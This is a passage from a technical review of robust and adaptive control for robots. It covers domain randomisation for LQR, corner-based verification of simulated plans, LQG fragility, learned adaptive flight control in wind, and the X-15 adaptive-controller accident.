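where T is the number of steps, ‖W + D‖ is the largest combined error, and c is a constant. Cutting the error to a quarter therefore halves the bound. For a task such as inserting a peg, where being 2 mm off earns nothing, closeness to the reference is not enough, and Harrison and colleagues expect the method to do badly with such rewards. The proof also does not give the tube's shape in the state space, so it cannot show that the robot will miss an obstacle.

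Contact breaks the assumption of smoothness. Suppose a gripper descends at 0.5 m/s and stops dead when it touches a table that is 1 mm higher than in the simulator. The simulated gripper is still moving just after the real one stops, so the model's speed is wrong by 0.5 m/s. Correcting the table's height to within 0.1 mm makes such moments about ten times rarer and reduces the average error accordingly, but the worst error is still 0.5 m/s. A bounded set W could include an error that large, but the theorem would then have to allow for a jolt of that size at every step, even when the gripper is in mid-air. Harrison and colleagues describe smoothness as fundamental to their guarantees and leave contact to future work.

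The tests were all simulated, using a car with five state variables and a two-link arm. On the car, the policy's cost was 1.5 to 5 times as high without the tracking controller as with it. On the arm, tracking did not clearly reduce the cost when the links were heavier than in training, because following the old trajectory took more torque. When the policy was trained on randomly varied parameters (domain randomisation), it did slightly better without tracking on the parameter errors it had trained for. Tracking still helped with hills and control errors, which the training had not covered.

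### Checking the corners of a box

The two-armed robot in *D-World* (Wen and Wang, 2026) routinely makes contact with objects, handling towels and putting bread in a toaster. A language model writes the scene as an executable simulation, called a digital twin, and corrects it as measurements come in. Before each short sequence of movements, the system runs the sequence in the twin and rejects it if it exceeds the robot's limits or doesn't produce the expected outcomes. This check uses a single best estimate of each parameter. In one episode, the twin's gripper lifted a slice of bread, but the real gripper slipped and left it in the rack. Reducing the bread's modelled thickness from 20 to 12 mm made the twin's gripper slip too.

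Wen and Wang therefore also state a condition under which success in simulation carries over to the robot. Take a box B of possible parameter values, with an interval for each parameter. Give every requirement of the task a margin, positive when the requirement holds. The requirements hold on the real robot if:

- some parameter vector in B reproduces all the real margins to within an error γ;
- the part of B where every simulated margin exceeds γ is convex, so that it contains the straight line between any two of its points;
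- every simulated margin exceeds γ at every corner of B.

The proof is short. A convex set that contains all the corners of a box contains the whole box, so the set also contains the parameter vector that matches reality.

Convexity is essential, but contact can easily violate it. For example, a robot might slide a cup along a counter, releasing it at 2 m/s, where it must not stop on a hotplate 20 cm wide. The near edge of the hotplate is between 40 and 42 cm from the release point, and the friction coefficient μ is between 0.2 and 0.6. The cup slides v²/(2μg), or 0.204/μ metres. At μ = 0.2 it crosses the hotplate and stops after 102 cm, and at μ = 0.6 it stops short of the hotplate, after 34 cm. It therefore clears the hotplate by at least 6 cm at all four corners of the box formed by the two ranges. At μ = 0.4 it stops after 51 cm, which is on the hotplate for every hotplate position in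 the range. If γ is 5 cm, every corner passes, but the cup stops on the hotplate for about two-fifths of the friction range.

Corner checks are sound for the LPV designs described earlier, where the passing values form a convex set. They would also be sound if every margin only rose or only fell as each parameter increased, but the cup's margin falls and then rises again. Wen and Wang acknowledge that convexity is an assumption the simulator does not guarantee. Simulating more points inside the box would expose this failure, but passing at those points would not prove convexity.

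The number of corners doubles with each added parameter, so checking every corner for ten uncertain parameters takes 1,024 simulations. D-World normally allows five to ten trial simulations per round, and checking the corners is optional.

The box may also miss the true parameters, because D-World estimates each interval while holding the other parameters at their current values. In an example by Wen and Wang, two parameters must add up to 1, with a tolerance of 0.1, and the current estimate of each is 0. D-World then gives each parameter the interval from 0.9 to 1, so the box excludes the consistent pair (0.5, 0.5). Even with a correct box, someone still has to supply γ, which covers the error that remains at the simulator's best parameter values. More parameter fitting cannot reduce that error.

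## One controller for a range of conditions

Wen and Wang's corner check tests a finished plan over a box of possible parameter values. A designer can also start with the box and look for a single controller that works for every plant in it.

Robust control designs one controller for the worst case in a set of plants. It requires some property, such as stability or a limit on cost, to hold for every plant in the set. Roboticists who train controllers in simulation more often use domain randomisation, which replaces the set with a probability distribution. The simulator draws masses, lengths or friction coefficients at random, and the algorithm looks for the controller with the lowest average cost.

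The two are easiest to compare for linear plants. Suppose that x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t plus random noise, that u = −Kx, and that J(K; A, B) is the LQR cost per step, averaged over an infinitely long run. Domain randomisation minimises

J_DR(K) = E[J(K; A, B)]

where E is the average over the distribution of plants. Robust control typically minimises the largest J(K; A, B) in the set instead. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, restrict the search to the jointly stabilising gains:

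{K : all eigenvalues of A − BK have magnitude below 1, for every (A, B) in the support}

The support contains all the plants that the distribution can produce. Noise keeps disturbing the state, so J is infinite for an unstable loop. A gain that fails to stabilise even 0.1% of the plants therefore has an infinite average cost. If some gain can stabilise practically the whole support, a gain that minimises the exact J_DR does so.

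### Optimal for one model

All this is necessary because the optimal controller for one good model does not always tolerate error. LQR does tolerate some, when it can measure the whole state. Engineers describe this tolerance by a gain margin, the range of factors by which the loop's gain can change before the loop becomes unstable, and a phase margin, the extra phase lag it can tolerate. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), on aircraft that rock from side to side in flight, uses the classical result for LQR, a gain margin from one half to infinity and a phase margin of 60° in each input channel. The pendulum described earlier illustrates the lower gain limit. Its LQR stiffness is at least twice what gravity requires, so a motor that delivers slightly more than half the commanded torque still holds the arm up.

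Most robots measure only part of their state, and the measurements are noisy. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control therefore adds a Kalman filter, which uses the model to estimate the state from the measurements. The combination is optimal for that model, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that it guarantees no stability margins.

His counterexample is an unstable plant with two state variables, one motor and one sensor. The feedback gain is f = 2 + √(4 + q), where q is the weight on errors, and the filter gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ), where σ is the strength of the noise that disturbs the plant. The loop becomes unstable if the motor exceeds its modelled strength by more than a fraction 1/(fd). This fraction is 5.6% for q = σ = 1 and 0.09% for q = σ = 1000. Since q and σ can be as large as we like, no positive margin holds for every LQG controller.

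*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) reports similar figures for a discrete-time version. The gain can vary only between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times its nominal value, and the phase by only 0.07°. A reinforcement-learning algorithm that solved this problem perfectly in a single simulator would produce the same fragile controller, so further training on that simulator would not make it more robust.

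Some LQG controllers are much more robust. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) derives how much model error a given LQG controller can tolerate, which depends on the plant. But fragile ones also occur in practice. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026), every LQG design that beat the hand-tuned controller on both performance measures had a poor phase margin. Adding a worst-case bound from robust control improved the margins.

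### What a single gain can cover

A plant with one state variable shows how far a fixed gain can stretch. Let

x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t, with u_t = −k x_t

Each step multiplies the state by a − bk, so the loop is stable when |a − bk| < 1. If b = 1, the gain k must lie between a − 1 and a + 1. To stabilise the loop for every a from a₁ to a₂, k must lie between a₂ − 1 and a₁ + 1, which is possible only if a₂ − a₁ < 2.

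Now let b be either +1 or −1, as with a motor that someone may have wired backwards, and let a be at least 1. For b = 1, k must be greater than a − 1, so it must be positive. For b = −1, k must be less than 1 − a, so it must be negative. No gain satisfies both conditions, so training cannot find one. The same holds by symmetry if a is −1 or less.

A controller with memory can stabilise a wider range of a than a fixed gain can. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with b = 1 and a = ±1.1. No fixed gain stabilises both values, because they are 2.2 apart and a fixed gain only works for values less than 2 apart. The rule u_t = −0.21x_{t−1} stabilises both. Without control, the state is multiplied by a² = 1.21 every two steps, whether a is positive or negative, so pushing against the previous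 state always works in the right direction. The same rule stabilises every a between −1.21 and 1.21.

Memory does not help a linear controller with the sign of b. Such a controller has a transfer function −N(z)/D(z), a ratio of two polynomials, and the eigenvalues of the closed loop are the roots of

(z − a)D(z) + bN(z)

If the leading coefficient is 1 and all the roots have magnitude below 1, this polynomial is positive at every real z ≥ 1. At z = a, it reduces to bN(a), which cannot be positive for both signs of b. A nonlinear controller could apply a small input, measure which way the plant moves, and then choose the sign of its gain, which is a simple form of adaptation.

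For larger plants, it may be hard to find out whether a suitable controller exists. Fujinami and colleagues cite a 1993 proof that, for three or more linear plants, no finite procedure of arithmetic and sign tests on the coefficients can decide in every case whether one linear controller stabilises them all.

### Choosing the range from data

Even if a suitable gain exists, the designer still has to decide which plants to include, usually from measurements. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compare three ways of using N experiments on a linear plant with unknown matrices A and B. They assume Gaussian noise and a fully measured state, and fit A and B by least squares.

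Certainty equivalence computes the LQR gain for the fitted plant as if it were the true one. Robust control minimises the worst excess cost over a confidence region around the fit, where excess cost is the cost above that of the best gain for each plant. Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over a uniform distribution on the same region. The region shrinks as data accumulate.

| Method | Leading term of the bound on excess cost | Proven number of experiments needed grows with |
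|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Robust control | n‖HF⁻¹‖/N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |
| Domain randomisation | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹¹ · max(1, ‖B‖)¹⁶ |

The table leaves out constants and the terms that all three methods share. H measures how sensitive the cost is to parameter errors, F measures how much information each experiment provides, and n is the number of unknown parameters. P is the true plant's LQR cost matrix, and it is large if the plant is hard to control. The radius r is how far the parameters can spread around their true values while one LQR gain still stabilises every resulting plant with some margin.

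Up to a constant factor, no method can make the excess cost fall faster than tr(HF⁻¹)/N, so domain randomisation is as efficient as possible when data is plentiful. The bound for robust control is at least as large. Fujinami and colleagues suspect the difference is real, because robust control always guards against the worst plant in the region, but have not proved it.

With little data, robust control can do better because it needs only a rough estimate. In one example, the true plant has a = 1.05 and b = 1, and control effort is heavily penalised. If a is estimated as 1.01, certainty equivalence gives k = 0.0424, which multiplies the state by 1.0076 at each step, so the plant stays unstable. Robust control stabilises it for any uncertainty set that includes the true value and lies between 0.3 and 1.8. A general theorem guarantees only r = 2 × 10⁻¹³ for this plant, whereas a direct calculation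 gives r = 0.75, so such formulas can greatly overestimate the number of experiments needed.

Domain randomisation has no such proven advantage, and its proven data requirement is even higher than that of certainty equivalence. In simulation, however, both randomisation and robust control stabilised a three-variable linear plant with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence, over 500 repetitions. Randomisation then improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. It also beat certainty equivalence with little data on a simulated nonlinear pendulum, but that test did not include robust control.

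The theory assumes that the true plant is linear, so with enough data the confidence region probably contains it. Fujinami and colleagues point out that roboticists also use randomisation to cope with effects the simulator leaves out, such as flexibility in joints it models as rigid, but their theorem does not cover that use.

### What short episodes hide

The argument that a minimiser of J_DR stabilises the support assumes an infinitely long run, but training episodes in simulation end. With the gain of 0.0424 from the example above, an error slightly more than doubles in 100 steps, which might look like sluggish control, and grows about 1,900-fold in 1,000 steps. A controller that runs 100 times a second reaches those points after one second and ten seconds.

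Minimising an average over short episodes can even produce a controller that is unstable on some robots. Suppose a = 1, b is +1 in 90% of robots and −1 in the rest, and training minimises the average squared error after ten steps. The best gain is about 0.058. It reduces the average by 42% compared with doing nothing, so the training curve shows improvement. But in the robots with b = −1, the error grows by 5.8% per step and is about 280 times its original size after 100 steps. With longer episodes, the best gain approaches zero, but it never stabilises both kinds of robot. If both signs are equally likely, the best fixed gain is zero, so the trained controller does nothing.

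Discounting has a similar effect. Reinforcement-learning algorithms often multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, so that later costs count less. The discounted cost stays finite as long as the state grows by a factor of less than 1/√γ per step. With γ = 0.99, the state can grow by up to 0.5% per step, or about 65% per second at 100 steps a second.

### Searching for the gain

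Discounting also helps find a stabilising gain. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, start with K = 0 and a γ low enough for the cost to be finite on every sampled plant. They reduce the average cost by gradient descent, raise γ a little, and repeat until γ reaches 1. At that point the cost is finite only if the gain stabilises all the sampled plants.

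The proof that the method reaches the best gain for the sample holds only if the plants are almost identical. It requires any two plants' A matrices, and likewise their B matrices, to differ by at most two millionths in norm. In the pendulum simulation, where mass and length vary by 25% either way, one entry of A alone varies by about 0.05. The method still worked there, and in the experiments large differences prevented convergence only when no single gain could stabilise all the plants.

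*On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) draws new plants at every gradient step, as roboticists usually do. It reports that, for the same computation, this produces better controllers and less variation between runs than using a fixed sample. The proof also requires the plants to be very similar and the starting gain to stabilise every plant in the support.

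Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie replace gradient descent with policy iteration. For the current gain, the algorithm computes the cost matrix and the spread of the state on each sampled plant. It then holds these fixed and solves one linear equation for an improved gain K̂. Jumping straight to K̂ might destabilise some of the plants, so the algorithm moves only part of the way:

K_new = K + α(K̂ − K)

If K stabilises all the sampled plants, a small enough α keeps them stable, because slightly changing a stable closed loop does not make it unstable. With a suitable α, the average cost also falls at every step until the gain stops changing. The proof that the final gain is the best requires a further assumption about the shape of the cost.

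The method assumes that jointly stabilising gains exist, and it must start from one. The pendulum simulation in Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie barely tests this assumption. Mass and length again vary by 25% either way, and the largest pendulum needs a stiffness of more than 15.6 N·m/rad. LQR for the nominal pendulum gives at least 19.7, so it already stabilises the whole range unless its weights make it extremely aggressive. The stability result also covers only the 50 sampled plants, and the gain may not stabilise others in the distribution's support. Testing the final gain on newly drawn plants would give a statistical bound on how common such failures are.

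The 2026 study of controllers with memory used a much wider range, with masses and lengths both between 0.5 and 5. Its algorithm lengthens the controller's memory whenever progress stalls. On ten sampled pendulums, it succeeded only when the controller could use the current state and the previous four. A direct calculation shows that a fixed gain of 300 on the tilt and 20 on its rate stabilises the study's model for every mass and length in the range. The difficulty was therefore in the search or in the cost it was minimising, although Fujinami and colleagues take the result as a sign that the plants are hard to stabilise with less memory.

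### The price of a wider range

A single gain that covers a wide range of plants controls each one less well than a gain designed for that plant. In the scalar example with b = 1, a designer who knows a can choose k = a, which removes an error in one step. If the designer knows only that a lies within w of some value, the best k for the worst case is that value, and each step then multiplies the worst-case error by w. A tenfold reduction takes four steps for w = 0.5 and 22 for w = 0.9. At w = 1, no single gain stabilises the whole range.

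Likewise, if the pendulum's mass and length both vary between 0.1 and 10, no fixed gain on the tilt and its rate stabilises both the largest and the smallest pendulum. The largest needs a stiffness of more than 1,000 to stay up. The controller updates every 0.01 seconds, and one update with that stiffness would move the smallest pendulum about 100 times as far as the error it was meant to correct.

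Averaging makes a controller less cautious than worst-case design does, because rare plants have less influence, but those plants may then perform badly. The designer can choose a compromise. In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami and colleagues also minimise the entropic risk

(1/t) log E[exp(t·J)]

When t is close to zero, this is nearly the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the worst case. Gradient descent converged for t = 1 in simulation, but the paper has no proof that it always does.

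### From simulation to a real pendulum

Domain randomisation has been common in robotics since 2017, well before most of this theory was developed. In their review, Nguyen-Le and Matni write that roboticists typically randomise masses, shapes and scaling factors, and for cameras also textures, lighting and field of view. Fujinami and colleagues cite its use in walking robots, drone racing and a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. The hand's controller was a recurrent neural network, whose memory lets it respond differently to different plants, so its success is not evidence that a fixed rule without memory would work.

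Fujinami and colleagues' own hardware test is much simpler, but the true parameters are known and two controllers can be compared directly. The test uses a rotary pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm with a free pendulum hanging from its end. The controller has to balance the pendulum upright while keeping the arm near the centre. The pendulum weighs 24 g and is 12.9 cm long, but the designers pretended to have only rough estimates of 50 g and 20 cm. They designed one LQR controller for those estimates and another by domain randomisation, with the mass drawn uniformly from 20 to 80 g and the length from 10 to 30 cm.

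Each controller had ten trials from the same hanging position. A separate controller swung the pendulum up, and the one under test took over within 20° of upright. A trial succeeded if the pendulum stayed up for ten seconds with the arm within 90° of the centre. The randomised controller succeeded nine times, and in the remaining trial it kept the pendulum up but the arm moved outside that range. The LQR controller failed all ten trials. In nine, it kept the pendulum up but the arm moved outside the range, and in the other the pendulum fell.

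That is a clear difference for ten trials each, but the trials used only one real pendulum, whose mass and length both lie inside the randomised range. The rough estimates are exactly the middle of that range, while the true values are near its lower end. The randomised gains are between 11% and 29% higher than the LQR gains, so part of the benefit may come from stronger feedback, which an engineer could have tried without randomisation. The test included no robust controller for comparison.

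No trial used a pendulum heavier than 80 g or longer than 30 cm, and none changed anything the designers had left fixed. Harrison and colleagues' randomised car policy still benefited from a tracking controller under this second kind of change, such as the addition of hills.

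## Controllers that adapt while they run

An adaptive controller changes its gains based on how the plant responds. It can therefore stabilise x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t for both b = 1 and b = −1, which no fixed gain can do when a is at least 1. Its guarantee depends on how quickly it can learn enough about the plant to control it.

### Learning which way a motor turns

Let a = 1.2 and x = 1. The controller is given a but not the sign of b. It first applies a small input, u = 0.1. The next state is 1.3 if b = 1 and 1.1 if b = −1, so without noise one nonzero input is enough to determine b. The controller then applies u = −1.2x/b, which brings the state to zero in one step.

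Noise makes this slower. If each step also adds a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.2, the controller needs about 22 inputs of size 0.1 to get the sign right 99% of the time. Meanwhile, the state grows by 20% per step and reaches about 55, ignoring the inputs and the noise. A real motor would have lost control long before then. If u is limited to between −1 and 1, the motor cannot bring back any state beyond 5, and the state passes 5 after nine steps.

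A stronger test input is safer here. With u = 1, the controller almost certainly gets the sign right after one step. Apart from noise, the state is then at most 2.2, and the motor can still recover.

### Cancelling an unknown force

Most adaptive controllers for robots estimate an unknown force. For a vehicle of mass m moving along a line at velocity v, the equation is

m v' = u + φ(x)a

Here φ(x) is a row of known functions of the state, called features, and a is a column of unknown constants. The vehicle should follow a desired velocity v_d, so its tracking error is s = v − v_d. The controller keeps an estimate â of a and applies

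u = m v_d' − Ks − φ(x)â

The first term supplies the desired acceleration, the second corrects the tracking error, and the third cancels the estimated force. If ã = â − a is the estimation error, then

m s' = −Ks − φ(x)ã

It remains to choose a rule for updating â. Consider a Lyapunov function that combines both errors,

V = ½ms² + ½ãᵀΓ⁻¹ã

where the positive definite matrix Γ sets the speed of learning. If a is constant, V changes at the rate

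V' = −Ks² + ãᵀ(Γ⁻¹â' − φᵀs)

The update law â' = Γφᵀs makes the bracket zero without using ã, which is unknown. That leaves V' = −Ks², so V never increases and both errors stay bounded. If the desired motion and the features are also bounded, s converges to zero.

The estimate â need not converge to the true value a. Suppose the vehicle experiences a drag of a₁ + a₂v newtons, where a₁ is 1 and a₂ is 2. At a steady 3 m/s the drag is 7 N. Estimates of 4 and 1 also give 7 N, so the controller cancels the drag exactly and the estimates stop changing. When the vehicle speeds up to 5 m/s, the true drag is 11 N but the estimate is 9 N, and the tracking error returns until the controller has adapted again. The controller can identify both constants only if the vehicle keeps varying its speed, a condition called persistent excitation.

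### What the proof assumes

The proof requires the force to be a combination of the features. If the real force is φ(x)a + d, V' gains a term sd, and V is certain to fall only while |s| is larger than |d|/K. A small d does little harm to tracking at first, but once |s| falls to |d|/K or below, the proof no longer rules out drift in â.

The coefficients a must also change slowly. If a varies, V' gains the term −ãᵀΓ⁻¹a', and the estimate lags behind the true value. A sudden change, such as a dropped payload, makes ã jump, and V usually jumps with it. The proof then applies again from the new state, but it does not guarantee that the tracking error stays small during the transition.

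Finally, the actuators must be able to cancel the force. The earlier pendulum, with a mass of 1 kg and a 5 N·m motor, falls when released from rest beyond 30.6°, even if the controller's mass estimate is exact.

### Learning features for wind

Sometimes physics supplies the features. If the wind blows at speed w along the vehicle's path and is faster than the vehicle, quadratic drag is

c(w − v)² = cw² − 2cwv + cv²

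The features 1, v and v² are then exact for every such wind, and only their coefficients change. A controller that uses these features could be designed from data in light winds and still adapt to strong ones.

The airflow around a quadrotor is harder to describe, because the wind interacts with the air the rotors push down. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) instead used a neural network to learn the features. They flew a 2.6 kg quadrotor along random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from 0 to 6.1 m/s. This gave 36,000 measurements of the force that their basic model did not explain. The network takes the quadrotor's velocity, attitude and four rotor commands, and returns four features. Each of the three force components has its own four coefficients, so the controller estimates only 12 numbers in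 flight.

Each training round uses two separate batches of data from one wind. Least squares fits the coefficients to the first batch using the network's current features. Training then adjusts the network so that the same coefficients also predict the forces in the second batch. This favours features that work with a small amount of new data from one wind, as they must in flight.

The drone leans into the wind, so its pitch indicates the wind speed. The feature network could learn to associate a steep pitch with a strong wind and build that wind's force into the features, which would then predict the wrong force when the drone pitched steeply in a light wind. O'Connell and colleagues therefore train a second network to identify, from the features alone, which of the six winds a measurement came from. They penalise the feature network whenever this is easy, which moves information about the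 wind from the features to the coefficients. This reduced the prediction error on separate test flights.

During flight, the controller updates its coefficients by the rule

â' = −λâ − PφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀs

where y is the measured unexplained force. The last term is the update from the earlier proof, with P in place of Γ. The middle term corrects the coefficients when the predicted force differs from the measured one, and R sets how much weight it gives to noisy measurements. P also changes in flight, much as a Kalman filter's uncertainty does, so that poorly known coefficients change faster. The first term pulls the coefficients towards zero, which stops them from drifting when the flight reveals too little about them.

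The theorem says that the position error converges exponentially to a ball of radius at most

C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖a'‖)

where the sum takes its largest value over time. Here d is the part of the force that the features cannot reproduce, ε is the measurement noise, and a' is the rate at which the wind changes the coefficients. The pull towards zero costs λ‖a‖, but it means that the theorem doesn't need persistent excitation.

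### Flying in twice the wind

In the test, the drone flew six laps of a figure of eight 2.5 m wide and 1.5 m tall, taking 6.28 seconds per lap. The strongest test wind, 12.1 m/s, was about twice as fast as the strongest training wind. All the training winds were steady, but one test wind varied as 8.5 + 2.4 sin t m/s.

The table gives the mean position error in centimetres. The first controller corrects for unexplained forces only through a slow integral term. INDI and L₁ are established methods that estimate the total unexplained force directly. The "constant features" version uses Neural-Fly's update rule without a learned network.

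| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear with integral term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L₁ adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Constant features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

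Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind tested. Using features learned on a smaller drone, about half the weight, increased the error by only 0.5 to 1.1 cm. But the benefit of learning shrank in stronger steady winds. Learned features reduced the error by 42% compared with constant features in still air, and by 22% at 12.1 m/s. One likely reason is that the drone leans further in a stronger wind, so the network receives inputs that were rare in its training data.

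In another test, the 85 cm wide drone flew repeatedly through gates 110 cm wide, in an average wind of 3.1 m/s, well within the training range. Outdoors, with GPS instead of motion capture and in a breeze of up to 17 km/h, it followed the figure of eight with a mean error of 7.5 cm.

The theorem's proof does not depend on the wind speed, so the error still converges to a ball at 12.1 m/s, which is beyond the training winds, as long as the motors can deliver the commanded forces. But the size of the ball depends on d, and O'Connell and colleagues have no bound on d for winds outside the training data. They prove a version of the theorem even for features that are always zero, in which case d is the entire wind force. The theorem therefore guarantees a bounded error in stronger winds, but not one as small as the 8.7 cm measured in the flights.

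The paper also proves that enough features and coefficients can reproduce any sufficiently smooth force to any desired accuracy. Suitable features therefore exist, but training on six winds may not find them.

Motor limits are a separate restriction. The drone's maximum thrust is 2.2 times its weight, so it can cancel a horizontal force of at most about 50 N while holding its height. O'Connell and colleagues leave control near the actuator limits to future work. The proof also assumes that the commanded force acts instantly. On the real drone, computing and sending a command took 15 to 30 milliseconds, and the drone then had to tilt before its thrust pointed the right way.

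### Rohrs's counterexample

Even a short unmodelled lag can destabilise an adaptive controller, as Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Their controller is designed for the plant y' = −y + 2u and should make the output follow y' = −3y + 3r, where r is the reference. It applies u = k_r·r − k_y·y and adapts both gains. The plant matches the target when k_r = 1.5 and k_y = 1, but without the lag it is also stable for any larger k_y.

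The true plant contains an extra lag, with transfer function

229/(s² + 30s + 229)

This lag settles about 15 times faster than the rest of the plant, so it seems safe to ignore. With it, however, the eigenvalues of the closed loop are the roots of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k_y

The loop is stable only while 31 × 259 exceeds 229 + 458k_y, which means that k_y must stay below about 17.

With a constant reference, the output settles at the right value whenever k_r = k_y + ½. Both gains can therefore rise together without causing a steady error, just as different drag coefficients gave the same force at 3 m/s. Even a small oscillation in the measurement makes them rise, because the update for k_y multiplies the tracking error by the measured output. The oscillation appears in both, so their product is positive on average. In the simulations of Rohrs and colleagues, k_y drifted upwards until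 the loop became unstable.

Engineers can remedy this by pausing adaptation when the error is no larger than the expected noise, restricting the gains to a known range, or adding a pull towards a fixed value, as Neural-Fly does. These remedies require information that the original proof did not, such as the size of the noise or a range of gains that the true plant tolerates.

### Controllers that stabilise almost anything

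Some adaptive controllers need little prior information about the plant. Mårtensson (1985) proved in *The Order of Any Stabilizing Regulator Is Sufficient A Priori Information for Adaptive Stabilization* that a single adaptive controller can stabilise every linear plant that some linear controller of a given order can stabilise. The designer has to know that order, which is the number of internal state variables in the linear controller, but not the plant's parameters or even the sign of its gain. The adaptive controller moves through a dense set of candidate controllers until the plant's output dies away.

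The theorem holds under these extremely broad conditions, but it guarantees only that the state eventually converges. Suppose a simpler controller has 20 candidate gains and tries each for five steps, and the error grows by 20% per step under every wrong one. If the last candidate is the right one, an initial error of 1 mm grows to 33 km before the controller tries it. In the linear model, the error can grow this large and still converge to zero afterwards. A real robot would reach its motor limits or hit a wall long before then. Mårtensson's guarantee also assumes that the plant is linear and does not change during the search.

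### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, the third X-15 rocket plane broke up during descent, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The aircraft's response to its controls varied greatly with speed and altitude, so it carried an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. This system raised its gains until it detected a small oscillation, then lowered them slightly, to keep them close to the highest stable value.

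An electrical disturbance had affected the control system earlier in the flight. The aircraft then drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin into a dive, but a rapid pitching oscillation developed. The MH-96 failed to lower its gain, although the increasingly dense air was making the control surfaces more effective.

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) examines how interactions between the aircraft's dynamics and its adaptive controller might have led to the instability and the crash. It then describes a replacement controller, based on a Lyapunov proof, that combines adaptation with gain scheduling and accounts for control surfaces reaching their limits.

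Orr and colleagues later re-examined the accident for NASA, considering the electrical disturbance and the pilot's displays as well as the adaptive controller. The aircraft was already off course and spinning before the final oscillation, and NASA's accident board concluded that Adams had probably misread an instrument. A better adaptive controller might have prevented the oscillation, but the electrical fault and the misread instrument were separate problems. The MH-96 also had no stability proof of the kind described above, so the accident does not show such a proof failing.

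### Learning to adapt from recent motion

In the methods above, a designer writes the update rule, but a neural network can also learn to adapt from examples. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) did this for a four-legged robot in *RMA*, short for rapid motor adaptation. In simulation, they trained a walking policy that received a short numerical code for the current friction, payload and other physical parameters. The real robot cannot measure these, so a second network learned to estimate the code from about half a second of recent states and commands. The robot could then adjust to new ground or a new load without further training. No theorem bounds the error of this estimate, and the second network learned only from conditions in the simulator.

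*Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2026) applies a similar idea to robot arms. A policy for an arm usually outputs target positions or velocities, which a faster low-level controller turns into motor torques. This low-level controller is part of the plant that the policy controls, so changing its stiffness changes the effect of every command. The best strategy may change too. People plugging in a USB connector with a soft arm press it against the port and feel around for the opening, but with a stiff arm they align it first because the same movement would jam it.

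Yang and colleagues recorded 2,880 demonstrations of four tasks, using six types of low-level controller with four gain settings each. Their policy receives three example trajectories, including the commands and the resulting motion, recorded under the low-level controller it is about to use. An encoder summarises these trajectories once, before the task starts, and the policy's weights do not change.

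The policy was tested on each type of low-level controller after being trained without it. Its average success rate was 50.3%, compared with 17.5% for a policy trained on the same pooled data without the examples (360 trials per method). On four unseen gain settings, the average rates were 52.0% and 28.5% respectively (200 trials per method).

Giving the policy the examples worked better than giving it information about the dynamics. In tests with a familiar low-level controller but no demonstrations of the task under it, a policy given the examples succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 27% for one given a fitted model of the controller's response and 12% for one given the controller's true settings. Examples that included contact also helped more than examples of free movement, with success rates of about 50% and 30%.

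The method requires a few expert trajectories recorded under the new low-level controller, though these may come from a different task. The encoder runs only once, so the policy cannot use it to respond if the stiffness changes partway through a task. The robot still fails in half of its attempts, even after a large improvement. All the tests used one type of arm in one laboratory, and the method offers no guarantee of stability or success.

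### Reusing experience from earlier runs

A robot that returns to the same conditions can save time by keeping its old data. McKinnon and Schoellig (2018), in *Experience Recommendation for Long Term Safe Learning-based Model Predictive Control*, tested this on a 900 kg ground vehicle that repeatedly drove the same path. They ran the vehicle unmodified, with 180 kg of gravel on board, or with its turning commands multiplied by 0.7, and did not give the controller this information.

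Every half second or so, the algorithm compares the last three seconds of driving with every earlier run on that part of the path. It fits a Gaussian process to each run and rejects the run if too many recent measurements fall more than three standard deviations from the process's predictions. It also rejects the run if the original, cautious model fits the recent data better. The controller then uses data from the best remaining run for the next stretch of path. If no run qualifies, the algorithm gradually removes old data from the controller's model, so the model returns to the cautious one with its wide error bounds.

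Over 30 runs, this reduced the total control cost by 37% compared with using data from only the previous run. The algorithm rejected all earlier runs 55% of the time in the first two runs, 19% in the next two and 4% in the two after that. Most of the reduction came after switches to the altered turning commands, because the gravel hardly changed the vehicle's response.

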